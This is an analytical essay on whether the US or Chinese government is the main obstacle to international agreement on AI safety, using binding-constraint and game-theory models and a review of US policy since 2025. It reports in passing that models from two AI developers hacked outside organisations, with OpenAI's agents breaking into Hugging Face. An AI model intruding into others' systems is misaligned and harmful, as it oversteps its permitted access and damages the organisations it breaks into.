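# The argument that Washington, not Beijing, is the main obstacle to agreement on AI

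## What does it mean to say that one government is the binding constraint?

The United States and China lead the world in AI investment, research and deployment and account for most of the field's progress, so any serious proposal for governing the most capable systems depends on whether their governments would act together. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on the risks of AI, and President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping returned to the subject when they met in 2026. Some people who want the two governments to go much further now argue that American refusals are a bigger obstacle to agreement than Chinese reluctance. In economists' terms, they claim that Washington is the binding constraint. This claim is narrower than it sounds, and checking it requires some definitions.

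### Who wants coordination and who distrusts it

Coordination covers any arrangement in which governments adjust their handling of advanced AI to one another, from a joint declaration to verified limits on development. The case for it starts from the fear that people will lose control of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that some of their models had hacked outside organisations. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts at pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says that safety work lacks time and that competition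 keeps reducing the time available. Neither the United States nor China wants to slow down alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on AI talks with China, said on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Coordination advocates want the United States and China to agree on measures against severe AI risks. They need not trust the Chinese government, and many don't. The Center for American Progress argues that self-interest is enough, because a rogue AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory rather than a Chinese one. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the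 Soviet Union worked together to prevent unintended nuclear detonations while remaining enemies on nearly everything else.

Hawks want the United States to keep its lead over China. They expect Beijing to deal in bad faith, doubt that anyone could monitor its compliance, and think an agreement would weaken America against its most serious rival. Some of this opposition comes from an older belief, described in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will gain irreversible dominance. Anyone who believes that will see a slowdown as a gamble with the country's future.

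How much people fear AI does not determine which camp they fall into, though, and Anthropic is the clearest case. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls for tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict Chinese users' access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that democracies can lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Part of its reasoning is that in a close race, companies would release models with fewer precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The paper also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which Anthropic expects to go best when America is far ahead. Since then Anthropic has also said that the world would benefit from a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development, which is an advocate's position. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response to the May paper in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company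 of ignoring evidence against its views on China. A hawk and an advocate can thus agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether a lead or a deal would do more to reduce the danger.

### Five levels of coordination

"Agreement on AI" could mean anything from a paragraph in a communiqué to inspectors in a data centre, and a government may welcome the first but refuse the second. It therefore helps to rank the possible agreements by how much both sides must give up.

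1. A joint declaration. The governments state a shared concern or principle, as at Bletchley. Trump and Xi's understanding of November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also belongs here as long as it remains a statement.
2. Incident warnings and information exchange. Each government tells the other about serious accidents or about its methods, and stays free to do as it likes at home. The two governments agreed in September 2026 on an incident channel, a line through which either can warn the other of a serious AI incident.
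3. Shared testing standards. Both governments apply the same tests to new models, or at least the same threshold for calling a model dangerous. In November Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange of that kind leads towards level 3 but stops short of it, because neither side has to adopt what it learns.
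4. Mutual limits on frontier development. Each government slows or caps its own developers on condition that the other does the same. This is pacing carried out by two countries, and it rests on each side's word and on whatever its intelligence services can find out.
5. Limits with inspection. The limits are the same, but the governments add verification, the means by which each side can check that the other keeps the agreement.

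Real proposals do not always fit on one ladder. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, the political scientists Hovi and Sprinz count an agreement as more ambitious if it has more parties, more issues, stricter rules or more authority above the states. They concede that this ranking fails when one agreement covers more issues and another has stricter rules. A promise about military AI, for example, is narrow but affects the gravest decisions a state makes. Governments may also disagree about which of the top two levels is harder to accept. A hawk who would refuse level 4 because he expects Beijing to cheat might accept level 5, since inspectors could catch the cheating, while a secretive government might sign a limit but refuse the inspectors. In such cases "how far would they go?" has no single answer, so one has to ask about each level separately.

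### Two consents and one ceiling

In optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best outcome within given limits, a constraint binds when the best available outcome is right at its limit. Suppose a bakery has enough flour for 100 loaves a day but oven space for only 60. It can bake at most 60, so the oven is the binding constraint. The flour has slack, meaning some is left over, and more of it would not increase output. A constraint's multiplier measures the gain from loosening it slightly. Here, oven space for one more loaf yields one more loaf, so the oven's multiplier is one, and the flour's is zero.

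Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, applied this idea to development economics. They argued that reformers in poor countries have limited political capital and should use it on the constraints whose easing would bring the largest gains, instead of working through a long list. The most glaring distortion may not be among them. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing could do almost nothing for growth if firms see little worth investing in. Similarly, when two governments resist an agreement, the louder or more offensive refusal need not be the one that limits it.

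The binding constraint on coordination is the factor that currently sets the limit, so only easing that factor would change the outcome. An agreement between two governments needs the consent of both. Arild Underdal, in a study of international fisheries, formulated what political scientists call the law of the least ambitious program. It holds that where every significant party must agree, and the parties judge a measure only on its own merits, they can adopt no more than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. If W is the highest level of coordination that Washington would accept and B is the highest that Beijing would accept, the highest level open to both is the lower of the two, min(W, B).

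Suppose Washington will accept an agreement up to level 2 and Beijing up to level 4. (The numbers are invented, and estimating the real ones is most of the difficulty.) They can then agree only up to level 2, so Washington is the binding constraint. If Beijing moves to 5, the limit is still 2. If Washington moves to 3, the limit rises to 3. If Washington moves to 5 while Beijing stays at 4, the limit is 4 and Beijing becomes the binding constraint.

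| Washington would accept | Beijing would accept | Agreement can reach | Who binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Washington |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | Washington |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Washington |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | Beijing |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | both |

In the last row, both governments stop at the same level. Both constraints then bind in the mathematical sense, but neither government can raise the outcome by moving alone. So neither Washington nor Beijing is *the* binding constraint, even though each refuses to go further.

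The lower number is also only an upper limit. Two governments that would both accept level 3 may still fail to reach it because they disagree over terms or neither has anyone to do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has an institution that is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models. If that is right, capacity is a third constraint on level 3, and it could bind even when both leaders are willing.

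Hovi and Sprinz review the known exceptions to Underdal's law. Several concern organisations that vote by majority or already have common rules in force, so they don't apply to a new agreement between Washington and Beijing. Two others do. First, only a party that the agreement cannot do without holds a veto, which is why the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect although the United States had repudiated it. Both governments are indispensable to a US-China agreement by definition, but other countries could adopt some measures without one of them. The second exception, side-payments, matters more. In the 1980s Britain resisted a European directive on pollution from large combustion plants, but gave way after the other members compensated its allies and left it isolated. Loosening export controls in exchange for Chinese acceptance of limits would also be a side-payment, and it could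 produce a more ambitious agreement than the two governments would accept if they judged AI measures on their merits alone.

The weakest assumption in the model is that the two numbers are independent. Bessent's reason for ruling out a pause was a prediction about China. The Center for American Progress sees two ways to read him. Either Chinese cooperation could change Washington's position, or Washington would find another reason to refuse. A credible Chinese offer would raise W only if the first reading is right, in which case Beijing could change the outcome even while Washington is the binding constraint. Much of the disagreement between advocates and hawks is about which reading is correct, and finding the lower number cannot settle it.

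### What the claim does and does not say

The two governments may accept different levels of agreement, so the claim about Washington can be true at one level and false at another. In the earlier case, Washington accepts nothing above level 2 and Beijing nothing above level 4. Washington is then the only obstacle to shared testing standards and to mutual limits without inspection. Both governments accept levels 1 and 2, and both refuse the inspected limits at level 5. Anyone who says that Washington blocks agreement on AI should therefore specify which agreement they mean.

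The claim must also specify a date. Washington was the reluctant party at level 1 in February 2025, when it declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which China signed. By the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, however, the two presidents were reaching understandings at that level.

In the model, Beijing's limit is harder to find out than Washington's, because if Washington refuses level 3, nobody asks Beijing to accept or reject it. Beijing's true limit might be 2, 3, 4 or 5, and in each case the two governments would sign the same documents. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because we know that Beijing's limit is at least 2 but have no upper bound. Chinese leaders do make statements on the subject. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, citing the Chinese state news agency, that at Shenzhen Xi called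 for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Hawks regard such statements as cheap talk, meaning that the speaker risks nothing by making them, so they are weak evidence of intentions.

If Beijing had refused first, Washington's limit would be the hidden one. A public refusal is also an imperfect measure of where a government would stop, since negotiators sometimes refuse to get a better offer. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. That is good evidence of his position that month, but weaker evidence of what he would do if Xi offered him a limit subject to inspection.

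Saying that Washington is the obstacle now doesn't mean that it is to blame. A bank that refuses a loan is the reason the borrower has no money, but it may have been right to refuse. A hawk can accept every number in the example, agree that Washington is the binding constraint, and approve because he thinks the agreements it refuses are bad ones. Blame also depends on why a government refuses. If Washington stays at 2 because of China's past behavior, or Beijing hesitates at 5 because American chip controls have convinced it that any inspection would be used to hold it back, the other government is partly responsible, but Washington is still the binding constraint.

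Which government would become the obstacle next is a separate question. Suppose that advocates persuade Washington to go from 2 to 5. If Beijing's limit is 4, agreement can rise by two levels. If it is 3, agreement can rise by one, and if it is 2, it cannot rise at all. An advocate who wants to focus limited political effort on Washington therefore needs both proof that Washington refuses and some reason to think that Beijing's undisclosed limit is well above Washington's.

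## Who blames Washington, and how does their argument run?

In September 2026, a few weeks before Xi was due to visit the United States, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz of the Center for American Progress urged the Trump administration to "outright ask" Beijing whether China is open to mechanisms for pacing AI development. People who blame Washington often point out that it hasn't asked this question. Conner, Murphy and Fritz don't blame Washington alone, though. They write that nobody knows how either government would respond, and they ask companies, other countries and civil society to keep the subject under discussion if "this administration or the Chinese government" won't engage.

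Their plan for the meeting starts with a technical briefing on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed by questions from the Chinese side. They take the idea from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University. She said that "a huge way to influence China is just to honestly show what we're observing". Then comes the question about pacing and, if both sides show interest, five results to aim for:

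- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as opposed to commercial competition;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and on keeping control of models;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

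These five measures are modest on the five-level ladder. The phone is at level 2, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel later that month. The declaration and the statement are at level 1, and a shared definition would be a step towards level 3. None of them limits anyone's development, so the report gives a reason to find out whether level 4 is possible but no evidence that it is. The United States could publish safety research without Beijing's consent. Conner, Murphy and Fritz think it might gain by doing so alone, because Chinese developers could build the findings into models that people download worldwide.

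### The argument in four steps

Others are blunter, as in the title of the New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a podcast episode from May 2026. The reasoning behind that kind of slogan has four steps:

1. An agreement on AI between the United States and China needs the consent of both governments.
2. Washington has declined arrangements that Beijing accepted.
3. Beijing says that it wants more coordination than now exists.
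4. Therefore a change in Washington would produce more agreement than a change in Beijing.

Step 1 is true of any agreement between two parties. Together with step 2, it shows only that Washington was the obstacle to the particular arrangements it declined, at the time it declined them. Step 3 is meant to extend the conclusion to agreements nobody has yet proposed, but it can't do that alone, because it covers what Beijing says and the conclusion depends on what Beijing would accept. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, that Beijing would accept much of what it says it wants on terms Washington could accept.

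The meaning of "agreement" also changes during the argument. In step 2 it covers declarations, but by step 4 most readers take it to mean limits on frontier AI. A government can sign a declaration without agreeing to limit its own AI development.

The comparison in step 4 also assumes that Washington's refusal doesn't rest mainly on what it expects Beijing to do. Bessent's remark about a pause suggests that it does, and if so, a Chinese move such as inviting inspectors might shift Washington more than any campaign by Americans would.

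Advocates who blame Washington mean at least three different things by it, and each needs its own evidence.

| Version | What Washington fails to do | Evidence the version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic | Sign what Beijing signs | A text that Beijing accepted and Washington refused, and that would have changed how somebody handles advanced AI |
| First-move | Ask Beijing about limits | Proof that American officials have not put the question, and some reason to expect a useful answer |
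| Leverage | Slow the American firms that set the pace for everyone | A measure of how far Chinese progress depends on American models |

### Washington will not sign

The diplomatic version of the argument relies mostly on the Paris summit of February 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that sixty nations, including China, signed the summit's declaration and that the United States and Britain refused. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* says there was "fairly decent progress" through the end of 2024, when the safety institutes of several countries met in San Francisco. In this account, Trump then took office, his administration told the Paris summit that it wanted AI deployed and had no interest in safety, and 2025 became "kind of a dead year for safety". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes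 a gentler complaint in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, writing that cooperation requires "a shift in mindset" from Washington because treating China only as a rival leaves less room to work on shared risks.

The US refusal to sign the Paris declaration is only limited evidence that Washington is blocking agreement. The declaration called for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, safe and "sustainable for people and the planet", and some people who worry about severe risks thought little of it. Peter Wildeford criticised Vice President JD Vance at the time for treating safety concerns as a Big Tech plot, but in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* he called the declaration "disappointing" and said he was glad that the US and UK hadn't signed it. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the earlier summits had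 been perhaps the most promising route to international coordination on safety and that this one was "centrally coordination against AI Safety". If he is right, signing would have done nothing for safety or would have harmed it. Britain also refused, fifteen months after hosting the Bletchley summit, so a government can reject the Paris text and still want coordination on AI risks.

The refusal does show the administration's attitude in early 2025, but that attitude did not last. The same speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations programme says that as late as March 2026 the Trump administration would have laughed at the idea that it would soon try to hold back an American model in the name of safety. It began to do so in April. The diplomatic version of the argument is therefore strongest for 2025 and needs fresh evidence for any later date.

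### Washington has not asked

Most advocates who blame Washington are making the first-move argument. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. In his TIME op-ed of 13 August, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse (2025) attacks a line of reasoning he finds throughout American policy and tech circles, that China doesn't care about AI safety, so America needn't either. He says the two governments last met on AI risks in May 2024, and that officials from both hinted that September at a second round, but none took place under Biden. He calls this "a missed opportunity". Tse blames American recklessness on this belief about China, but he doesn't claim that Beijing proposed a meeting and Washington turned it down.

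Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026) is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter of a joint US-China pause keeps having to explain to an opponent that he doesn't mean a unilateral one. The supporter concedes that it's "not obvious that China would agree to pause", but wants to "get the offer out there" anyway, along with a framework that both governments could use after a serious warning. He also argues that China has reason to agree, since it is losing the race and so has a stronger incentive to stop it. That argument assumes China expects to stay behind, because a country that is catching up would lose its chance to take the lead if it accepted a freeze. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported in July that China had spent the year closing the gap.

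Alexander also quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at that spring's protests for an AI pause, who comes closest to using the binding-constraint claim as a rule for where to direct effort. Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else. He says he concentrates on America because "China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating." China could have shown more interest than America and still have shown little, so his comparison is a reason for activists to start with America but doesn't establish how much agreement they could get.

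Zvi Mowshowitz made the claim most bluntly in *AI #161 Part 2*, in late March 2026. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defense, had told Axios that it was "absolutely possible" for the two countries to agree on rules for future uses of AI. Mowshowitz agreed, provided that America wanted an agreement, "which it doesn't". He thinks such agreements are rare largely because there is so little interest in them, but he gives no evidence there about what Beijing would accept. He isn't asking for a pause now, but he wants the technical and diplomatic groundwork in place in case the world needs one. The same issue of his newsletter quotes Senator Bernie Sanders making the first-move argument in public. When a reporter asked whether his proposed moratorium on new data centres would hand the race to China, Sanders replied that in a sane world American leaders would sit down with China's.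 He added that Chinese scientists "fairly high up in the government" share his fears.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, so the claim that nobody has asked Beijing anything about AI is literally false, although the meeting stalled, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The claim is a fair description of the next two years, since Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* could still call Geneva the only official AI dialogue between the two governments in May 2026. Trump and Xi agreed that month to restart the talks, and Concordia AI noted at the time that Bessent described their aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The claim therefore survives as a narrower complaint that American officials talk to Beijing about hackers and terrorists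 but not about whether either government would slow its own developers.

In this form, it is a good argument for asking Beijing as an experiment, which requires no assumption about the answer. But without knowing the answer, the argument can't establish that Washington is the obstacle, and if Beijing said no, that claim would fail at that level. The argument also doesn't explain by itself why Washington should be the one to ask, since Chinese officials could ask the same question. The best reason available is that the July incidents happened in American laboratories, so American officials have more to disclose.

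### Washington controls the frontier

The leverage version of the argument treats an agreement as almost unnecessary. *America First*, a newsletter essay from late July 2026, contrasts two claims by American AI leaders. They warn that China will overtake the United States if the United States slows down, but they also complain that Chinese labs make progress by distillation, which means training on the output of American models. The essay argues that if the complaint is accurate, Chinese progress depends on American progress, and slowing American models might slow everyone, with "no treaty required."

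If this is right, it removes step 1 of the argument above, because Washington could get much of what a treaty would deliver without Beijing's consent. Washington would then be responsible for the pace of AI in a stronger sense than the binding-constraint claim requires. But the author calls the idea speculation that is not "particularly empirically grounded", and points out that Chinese labs are talented and have pioneered techniques that American labs now use. The argument also lacks an estimate of the share of each new Chinese model's abilities that derives from public American models.

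Even if the number is high, the lever works only on releases, because Chinese labs can copy only what American companies release. The essay counts this as an advantage, since American labs could keep advancing internally and hold their lead. But the models that hacked outside organisations in July were internal. A slowdown in releases would hold back Chinese imitators and would do much less to reduce the danger that made people want pacing.

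### From "Beijing signed" to "Beijing would accept limits"

Every version of the argument except the one about leverage needs evidence that Beijing would accept limits on frontier AI. Advocates mostly cite China's domestic regulation. Tse lists a Politburo study session on AI risks in April 2025, a national emergency plan that names AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, compulsory safety assessments before release, and the removal of more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for much of the past twenty years, calls the belief that China won't slow down "complete BS" in a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He says that China regulates AI more than Europe does, that its internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release,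 and that developers are liable for the harm they cause.

This refutes the idea that Beijing leaves AI alone, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept pacing. Graylin himself tells Americans that they can regulate AI because regulation in China "really hasn't slowed them down that much". We can't infer from Beijing's acceptance of rules that barely slow development whether it would accept rules meant to slow it.

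His better evidence is that China turned down an offer of advanced American chips, which he takes as a sign that it isn't moving as fast as it can towards artificial general intelligence. Beijing did give up some speed by refusing them, but by his own account it did so to build up Chinese chipmakers and become independent of American technology. A government with that priority might welcome a slower race and still be a difficult partner for an agreement that lets foreigners into its data centres.

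*MAD problem*, an article from May 2026, describes an event at the US Capitol in late April where Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it. That is the most direct support for the missing premise in any of these texts, but it comes from advisers. According to the same article, neither country wants to slow its own development and risk giving the other an advantage. Hajdari wrote two months later that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down. When The Wire China asked one interviewee whether the Chinese AI leaders who care about safety have any say in policy, he called the question fair and said that opinion in China varies, as it does in the United States.

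Advocates have studied the Chinese side less than the American side. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* is one exception. It examines how a treaty plan against superintelligence might fail given the incentives inside China's political system, which it calls a "relatively neglected angle". Evidence that would fill the gap could include Beijing holding back one of its own leading developers at a real commercial cost, or proposing a text that names a limit and says who would check it.

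### Advocates who blame both governments, or the rivalry

Many people who want strong agreements don't single out Washington. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published one of the most demanding proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. The obstacle it emphasises is a lack of trust between the parties, which is why much of the plan concerns verification. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* asks both Xi and Trump to sign a treaty that would restrict development only once models come too close to causing global threats.

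ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says that neither side trusts the other to judge anyone's intentions, and that they expect very different things from the talks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that technology competition itself has held up an international safety framework, though it also faults American efforts to slow Chinese companies. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* goes furthest. Many in Washington hope for narrow AI deals within an otherwise hostile relationship, as with the Soviet Union, but the author doubts that these would be enough without much deeper economic, cultural and scientific ties.

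Saying that the rivalry is the obstacle can be a definite claim about incentives, though it can sound like a refusal to choose between Washington and Beijing. Suppose that each government can either pace or race, and that each gets a payoff of 3 if both pace, 1 if both race, 0 if it paces alone and 2 if it races alone. (The numbers are invented and only their order matters much.) If a government thinks that the other will pace with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from pacing and 1 + *p* from racing, so pacing is better when *p* is above one half. Both governments would rather both pace, but they race as long as each expects the other to. Neither government is the obstacle in this case, and anything that makes either more confident that the other will pace helps, including a simple question followed by a credible answer.

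If racing alone is instead worth 4, because the winner gains lasting dominance, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* whatever the other side does. Reassurance then achieves nothing, and only an agreement that catches and punishes cheating would help. Bessent's remark that America can't pause because the Chinese won't fits the first set of payoffs, while the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence gains irreversible dominance fits the second. The first-move version of the argument assumes that both governments, not just Beijing, hold the first set.

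The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects the framing for a different reason, because it expects the most important decisions to be made within each country, driven by national and political self-interest, rather than through negotiations. It still favours talks, since they can make systems in both countries safer and let each side see what precautions the other takes or neglects. On that view, persuading Washington to restrain its own companies would be very valuable even if Beijing never signed anything, for reasons that have little to do with who is blocking an agreement.

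## What has Washington refused since January 2025?

People who fault Washington mainly cite the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, which China signed and the United States refused to sign. The strength of that example depends on what the signatories agreed to.

### What governments promised in Paris

France made its summit larger and more optimistic than the ones before it. Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from 30 countries and limited it to safety. President Emmanuel Macron brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and wanted to discuss adoption and investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

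In the final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories affirmed six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, "taking into account international frameworks for all"; innovation without too much market concentration; better jobs; environmental sustainability; and more coordination in international governance. A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. The signatories also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work and welcomed another observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to study its energy use. They repeated a promise from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, to create an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

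Safety takes up one short paragraph of the statement. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, took note of the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". They didn't mention loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons. A footnote in the French presidency's version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the text to civil uses, so it doesn't cover military AI, which governments discuss at separate summits.

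CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. Other totals differ, mostly because of which signatories they include. The Canadian page lists 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's first list has 73 entries because it includes bodies such as UNESCO and the company Hugging Face, and lists Estonia twice. Both lists include China but not the United States or Britain.

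The two governments that refused had nearly opposite complaints. A British spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough on the harder questions of national security. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That account comes from press reports, not an official explanation, but it fits the text. A negotiator with those objections would obviously want to strike out the clause on international frameworks and the priority on international governance.

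Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's broader view in his speech to the other leaders. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He mainly criticized Europe, arguing that hasty legislation could kill the industry, that the EU's Digital Services Act pushed American companies into censorship, and that its privacy rules hurt small firms. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* quotes him telling foreign governments that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter rules on its technology companies. He also warned about authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance, which CSIS reads as a hint at China. He said some of these regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence, and The American Bazaar reports that he promised to block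 such attempts, "full stop".

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech and fairly described it as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation. But Vance's attack on European privacy law didn't show whether he would make a narrow deal with Beijing about a specific danger, and the same administration agreed to an incident channel with Beijing nineteen months later.

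### What the refusal blocked

The refusal blocked very little. All members of the Council of the European Union voted to endorse the statement four days before the summit opened, and the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classifies it as a non-binding instrument. The public-interest platform had nine founding countries and didn't need an American signature. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue were set up anyway. The signatories accepted no restrictions on developing or releasing models, so American and Chinese laboratories would have carried on in the same way if Vance had signed.

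Some of the people most worried about AI wanted governments to refuse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Britain refused to sign the Paris text because it considered the text too weak, so a refusal there is a poor measure of how much a government would agree to. The American refusal doesn't show whether Washington would have accepted level 1.

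The refusal is better evidence of Washington's attitude. Signing would have had almost no downside, yet in its fourth week the Trump administration accepted at least some diplomatic damage by turning down a statement that nearly every American ally had signed. An administration that wanted to keep the Bletchley process alive would probably have signed and voiced its objections.

### Dominance as policy

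Washington had set out its position before Vance flew to Paris. On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his advisers to write an action plan. The order doesn't name China. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the change as a new approach that promotes innovation and keeps regulation from holding the industry back. Only two months before the order, Biden and Xi had agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

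How far a policy of dominance rules out agreement with China depends on whether officials care more about sustaining America's lead or enhancing it. If the United States is ahead and both countries slow down by the same amount, it sustains its lead, perhaps for longer than it would in a race. But it can't enhance its lead under an agreement that holds both sides in place. Level 4 is therefore compatible with the order's aim of sustaining American dominance, and a president who wanted such a deal could defend it in those terms.

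The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 is more explicit about China and about international bodies. In the plan's third pillar, on international diplomacy and security, the White House wrote that it supports like-minded countries working together on AI, but that too many international efforts had pushed for burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reproduces the passage. The complaint about Chinese companies is specific enough to check, but it concerns surveillance standards, not the loss of control that worries advocates. The plan also told officials to argue for American positions inside these bodies and did not tell them to leave. It assigned a Commerce Department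 centre to test frontier models for threats to national security.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the plan to Asia-Pacific ministers two weeks later. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, said the aim was for America to stay in the lead and become "the global partner of choice". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the objective of an executive order on AI exports, also from July, as getting the world to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The administration was thus making a rival offer of partnership, in which other countries would buy American systems and American rules would come with them. Beijing could hardly accept that offer, and it isn't the kind of coordination that advocates have in mind.

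Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a new frontier model before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing or approval, and that it doesn't explain what officials should evaluate during the 30 days beyond whether the model falls under the order. This bears on level 3, because a president who won't require tests at home can offer Beijing a shared testing standard only if his companies volunteer to meet it. Officials went further than the order that summer by also holding up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

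### The United Nations creates a panel

In August 2025, the General Assembly passed a single resolution creating both of the bodies that the Paris signatories had endorsed. The panel has 40 experts who assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and the Global Dialogue is a forum where governments discuss policy. The United States, which had refused the Paris statement six months earlier, let the resolution pass. The European Union's speaker welcomed the consensus on the text, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

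Consensus at the General Assembly means that no country insisted on a vote, so it is evidence of tolerance, not enthusiasm. But that morning the American delegate demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. Washington was willing to stand alone in that session but didn't do so over AI.

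At a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, Kratsios said that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control or govern AI centrally (Axios, 2025). According to CSIS, he called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism". NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, backed a central role for the UN. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that year, the US government called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive".

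Trump had been friendlier in his speech to the Assembly the day before Kratsios spoke. He promised that the White House would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The offer has some value, because most arms-control proposals lack verification, but it would use AI to police an existing ban on biological weapons without restricting AI itself.

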